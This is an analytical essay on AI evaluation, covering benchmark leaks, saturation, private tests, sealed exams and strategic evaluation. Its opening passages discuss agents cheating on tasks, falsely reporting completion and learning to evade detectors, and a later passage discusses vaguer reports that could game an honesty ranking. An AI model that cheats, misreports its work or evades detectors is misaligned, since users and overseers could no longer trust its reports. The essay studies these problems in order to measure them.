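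*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat while carrying out complex tasks. Users benefit if that is true, however the companies achieved it. But as Google's run shows, a drop in cheating that evaluators confirm by inspecting the finished work is much better evidence of progress than a change in what models say about cheating.

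The same distinction helps in deciding what to train on. If an agent deletes a file without permission, a program can check whether the file is still there, and the agent can't pass by describing its actions differently. There is no similar record of the agent's intentions, so if training penalizes text that sounds deceptive, the agent can change its wording and keep the same intentions. Training against faults that show up in outcomes is therefore safer, although an agent could still learn to cause damage that the program doesn't check for.

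Researchers could measure the risk directly by training a model with a known fault against one of several independent detectors. If the model then misbehaved less and the other detectors still caught the remaining cases, the training would have worked. If it misbehaved as often as before but none of the detectors flagged it, the training would have taught it to evade even the detectors not used in training, and holding back a second detector would not protect the developer.

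Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help a developer see whether a penalty is reducing shortcuts overall or mainly those the model takes openly, in time to change the training.

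### Arena's public ranking of alignment

Most alignment tests have been internal, so a good result brought a developer limited publicity. In October 2026, Arena announced its Alignment Index, which ranks models publicly. According to IT之家, the index measures whether a model does things the user did not ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

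The index has an advantage over a fixed set of invented scenarios, because an ordinary request from a visitor gives a model few signs that anyone is testing its alignment. The faults also matter to users. For example, a programmer who believes a false report that all the tests pass may release broken software.

A high rank is still limited evidence of broader alignment, because the three behaviours don't include sabotage or hidden goals. A model could also score well because it is competent enough to finish its tasks and so has little to lie about.

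Developers now have a commercial reason to improve their rank, and Arena already shares conversations with the companies whose models it tests. A company could raise its rank by using these conversations to train its model to check its work before reporting success, which would be a real improvement. It could also end up with a model that ranks higher because it writes vaguer reports. "I have updated the payment code" is harder to mark as false than "all 40 tests pass", even if the payment code doesn't work.

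There is no evidence so far that any company has trained its models to score well on the index. If one does, evaluators could check whether the new model is more honest by giving it and the old model private tasks whose completion a program can verify, then comparing each model's report with what it did. They would need to count vague reports separately, because otherwise a model that had only stopped making definite claims would appear to have become more honest.

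## Hidden and renewed tests

The usual remedy for leaked or overused tests is to hide the questions or keep replacing them. Either step makes it hard for a model to score well by remembering answers. But a developer who has never seen the questions can still know what kind to expect and train on thousands of similar ones. Hiding the questions also doesn't fix a grader that favours long answers or stop a developer from testing 20 models and publishing only the best score.

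### What a developer learns from each submission

Developers learn a little about a secret test every time they submit a model. On a test of 1,000 questions, the number of right answers can take 1,001 values, so a score carries at most about 10 bits of information. If the owner also reveals which answers were right, the limit rises to 1,000 bits. Information from scores alone adds up over repeated submissions, as in the attack Blum and Hardt described.

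The questions can also leak, because a developer that runs its own model, as on Arena, receives all of them and can keep copies. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that AI tests therefore need stricter secrecy than the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose candidates can remember only a little of what they read. The copied questions don't include answers, but a developer could pay experts to write them.

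The main designs differ in what they reveal:

| Design | What a developer learns from one submission | What it can still prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The score, and the questions if it runs the model itself | The subject and format |
| Public and private halves | The same for the private half | Questions like those in the public half |
| Dated questions | The score, and often the questions once the round is over | Types of question that return each round |
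| Generated variants | The score, and one version of each question if it runs the model itself | The templates behind the variants |
| Hidden judge | Whatever feedback the owner allows | The judge's criteria |
| Sealed exam | Nothing until its entry is final | Questions like those in earlier exams |

Splitting a benchmark into public and private parts is common, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A much higher score on the public part suggests a leak. But if a developer trains on imitations of the public questions, both scores can rise together, keeping the gap small.

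Evaluators who use dated questions count only those written after the model's training data ends. In an early comparison cited by Truong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, all of them easy. New questions expose memorized answers, but developers can still learn what kinds of questions a test usually includes, as they did with Arena despite its constant supply of new prompts.

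Other benchmarks use a program to generate new versions of each question, for example by changing the numbers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrasts this with fixed sets of unpublished problems, which may eventually enter training data. Generated questions don't run out, but a model can learn the method that solves every version of a question.

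*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam in which each developer submits one finished model before seeing any task, and the organisers run all the models under the same conditions. A developer therefore can't enter 27 variants and publish the best, as Meta could on Arena. It could still choose its entry by testing variants on an imitation of the exam.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) suggests using test questions that a model can answer but cannot learn from. It outlines how differences between running and training a model might make this possible, and calls on other researchers to develop the method. Even if the method works, developers could still write similar questions in ordinary text and train on them.

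### A hidden judge with generous feedback

*EdgeBench* (2026), published in July by the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks in fields such as science, software and finance. An agent gets at least 12 hours for each task. ByteDance has released 51 of the tasks.

The agent works in an isolated software environment, with the task materials and some tests of its own. A second isolated environment holds the hidden test cases and marking criteria. When the agent submits its work, the judge marks it there and returns feedback. The system also marks the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results.

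ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* hides its tests to keep the agent from reading the answers, but the feedback is often detailed because ByteDance wants to measure how well agents learn from it. A web page about the benchmark mentions feedback such as scores, error messages and hints.

In one task, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It could submit once every two minutes, or about 360 times in 12 hours, and it submitted 224 times. Only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but together those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. Separate scores for each part of the work helped the agent find its weakest part, the motion of the two black holes. It raised that score from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour, using 17 submissions.

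Luck does not explain all such gains. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, compared with 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best.

However, the same judge gave both the feedback and the final score. Scoring the finished work on a second set of hidden cases would show how much of the gain carried over to new cases.

### New problems in an old style

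GSM1k was an early and careful attempt to renew a test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept them private. A model that had memorised GSM8K's questions should do worse on the new ones.

Comparing scores on old and new problems works only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They also showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

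These are the scores (in %) for some of the models:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Even Math-Shepherd, with one of the largest drops, solved three-quarters of the new problems.

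The leading companies may have cleaned their data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues think it is more likely that these companies' models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong model also has less to gain by memorising answers. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems, so memorising every GSM8K answer could have added only about 7 points to its score.

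Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score dropped even though it assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model passed on information about the solutions. They also suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

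The figures for single models are less reliable than the overall pattern. With a different prompt format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. A DeepSeek maths model went from a gain of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4, probably because it had scored only about 20% on each test with the first format.

A small drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k is good evidence that a model does not depend on memorised questions. But GSM1k closely copies GSM8K's style, so unlike Thankaraj and colleagues' rewritten problems, it doesn't test whether the model can handle the same mathematics in an unfamiliar setting.

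Leaks may also do less harm to rankings than to scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the usual ranking of 47 public models with one that used paraphrased questions to correct for leaks, and found a correlation of 0.997. The method correctly detected leaks in models deliberately trained on test questions, but it may miss some inflation, since training on a question can also help a model answer a paraphrase. The result also depends on leaks being similar across models, and they were not similar for ERNIE and its rivals.

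### Saturation and loss of validity

A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest level anyone has reached and too close together to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for the causes by comparing 60 text benchmarks on 14 properties, such as age, size and who wrote the questions. They used this index:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

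The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models, and close to 0 when the gap is clear. The researchers count an index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did keeping the test private. In conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list as a myth the idea that private test sets protect against saturation.

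The evidence on secrecy is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the rate of high saturation from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of four private benchmarks were highly saturated. The finding about experts is uncertain too, since crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth scores 86%, the index is 0.79, which is high. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.0005. When the researchers used the actual numbers, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order changed little. The study is therefore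 better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The link between saturation and test size also comes partly from the formula, which gives larger tests a smaller standard error.

Scores on a saturated test can still be valid. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can show that models have mastered a task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both scored above 90% on GSM8K, which left little room to rank them, but their results on GSM1k confirmed that they could solve such problems. Conversely, a test's scores can be widely spread but badly inflated if some developers trained on its questions and others did not.

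Even a perfectly secret test will saturate once the best models can answer nearly all of it. Saturation of private tests is therefore not evidence that they leaked or that secrecy failed to keep their scores accurate.

A saturated test can still be useful. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* corrected errors in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and argues that the benchmark can still reveal differences in reliability and efficiency. *Make Benchmarks Live Again* warns that if a test is replaced with a harder one, the new questions may measure a different ability.

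### Specialising without a leak

A developer that knows which abilities a test covers has a reason to neglect the others, even if every question stays secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs but knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know about tasks that the evaluator doesn't. The game has three steps:

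1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer decides what its model should be good at.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing from being good at tasks that aren't on it. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever such a list leaves out some tasks, the developer's best choice can differ from what is best for society. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden set, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might be in the set.

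In a simplified example, maths and coding matter equally, and a model's score on each task equals its skill. The developer has limited resources, so the squares of the model's two skills can add up to no more than 1. A model that specialises in maths scores 1 on maths and 0 on coding, an average of 0.50. An even split gives about 0.71 on both.

Suppose the evaluator can test only maths. If the developer knows this, it trains only for maths, because splitting its effort evenly between maths and coding would lower its published score from 1 to 0.71. If it thinks the test is equally likely to cover maths or coding, it trains for both, because an even split has an expected score of 0.71 and specialising has 0.50. The evaluator then gets a model that is better at coding, even though it has no coding test.

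This works only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. If the evaluator publishes its tasks after each round, the developer will notice that they are all maths. In the paper's model of learning, the developer gives these observations a weight of m / (m + N) after m published tasks, where N is the total number of possible tasks. The table assumes that N is 400, half in each subject, and that the evaluator publishes ten maths tasks per round.

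| Situation | Chance of maths, as the developer sees it | Maths skill | Coding skill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, hidden tasks | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After 10 rounds | 60% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| After 40 rounds | 75% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Published list, maths only | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Truong and colleagues also prove a general limit on how much society loses:

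loss ≤ 4B · TV

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. TV (total variation distance) measures how far the developer's expectations are from society's needs. The limit can be much higher than the actual loss. After ten rounds in the example, TV is 0.1 and B is 1, so the limit is 0.4, but the actual loss is about 0.01.

Publishing fewer tasks per round slows the developer's learning but makes each score noisier. In the model, the lasting solution is for the evaluator to find out what the test misses, for instance from users' complaints, and add it. In simulations based on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the loss rose at first and then fell when the evaluator did this, but kept growing when it never did. Real evaluators may be too slow, though. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's large collection of benchmarks, gained only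 about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

The simulations show what developers would do if they behaved as the model assumes, and real companies may behave differently. The fixed budget is also a strong assumption, because learning maths may make a language model better at coding too. But the basic problem is real. In the BETR experiments, selecting data for ten benchmarks lowered the average score on 39 others.

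### The costs of secrecy

Errors are common in new questions, and secrecy makes them harder to find. The GSM1k team had a second person solve each of 2,108 draft problems and discarded the roughly one third that failed the check. If the owner of a private test skipped this step, outsiders would see only the scores and could not tell that some answers were wrong. By contrast, SWE-bench Verified's tests are public, so outsiders can check OpenAI's complaints about them.

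In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a test's content but publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answers and marking rules. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT's owner keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency, NIST, tests face-recognition systems on secret images and publishes detailed reports.

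This advice partly conflicts with the game, in which developers train more broadly when they know less about what the evaluator can test. A published design helps users interpret a score, but developers can also learn from it what they can neglect. An evaluator could publish the test's general field and the evidence that it is valid without revealing which topics the next round will include.

When a test is secret, people also have to trust whoever owns or funds it. NIST is a government agency with no commercial stake in the results, but Scale AI, which runs private tests called SEAL, also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble the test tasks, which would give Scale AI's customers an advantage even if no question leaked. OpenAI has invested in FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished maths problems that evaluators use to test its models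 and those of its rivals. These ties don't show that a score is wrong, but outsiders have few ways to check the scores on a private test.

Replacing a test is also expensive. Scale AI paid the people who wrote and checked GSM1k about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set. It promised to publish the problems when three independently developed open models reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. Outsiders can check the questions once they are published, but that is too late for anyone who has already chosen a model by its score.
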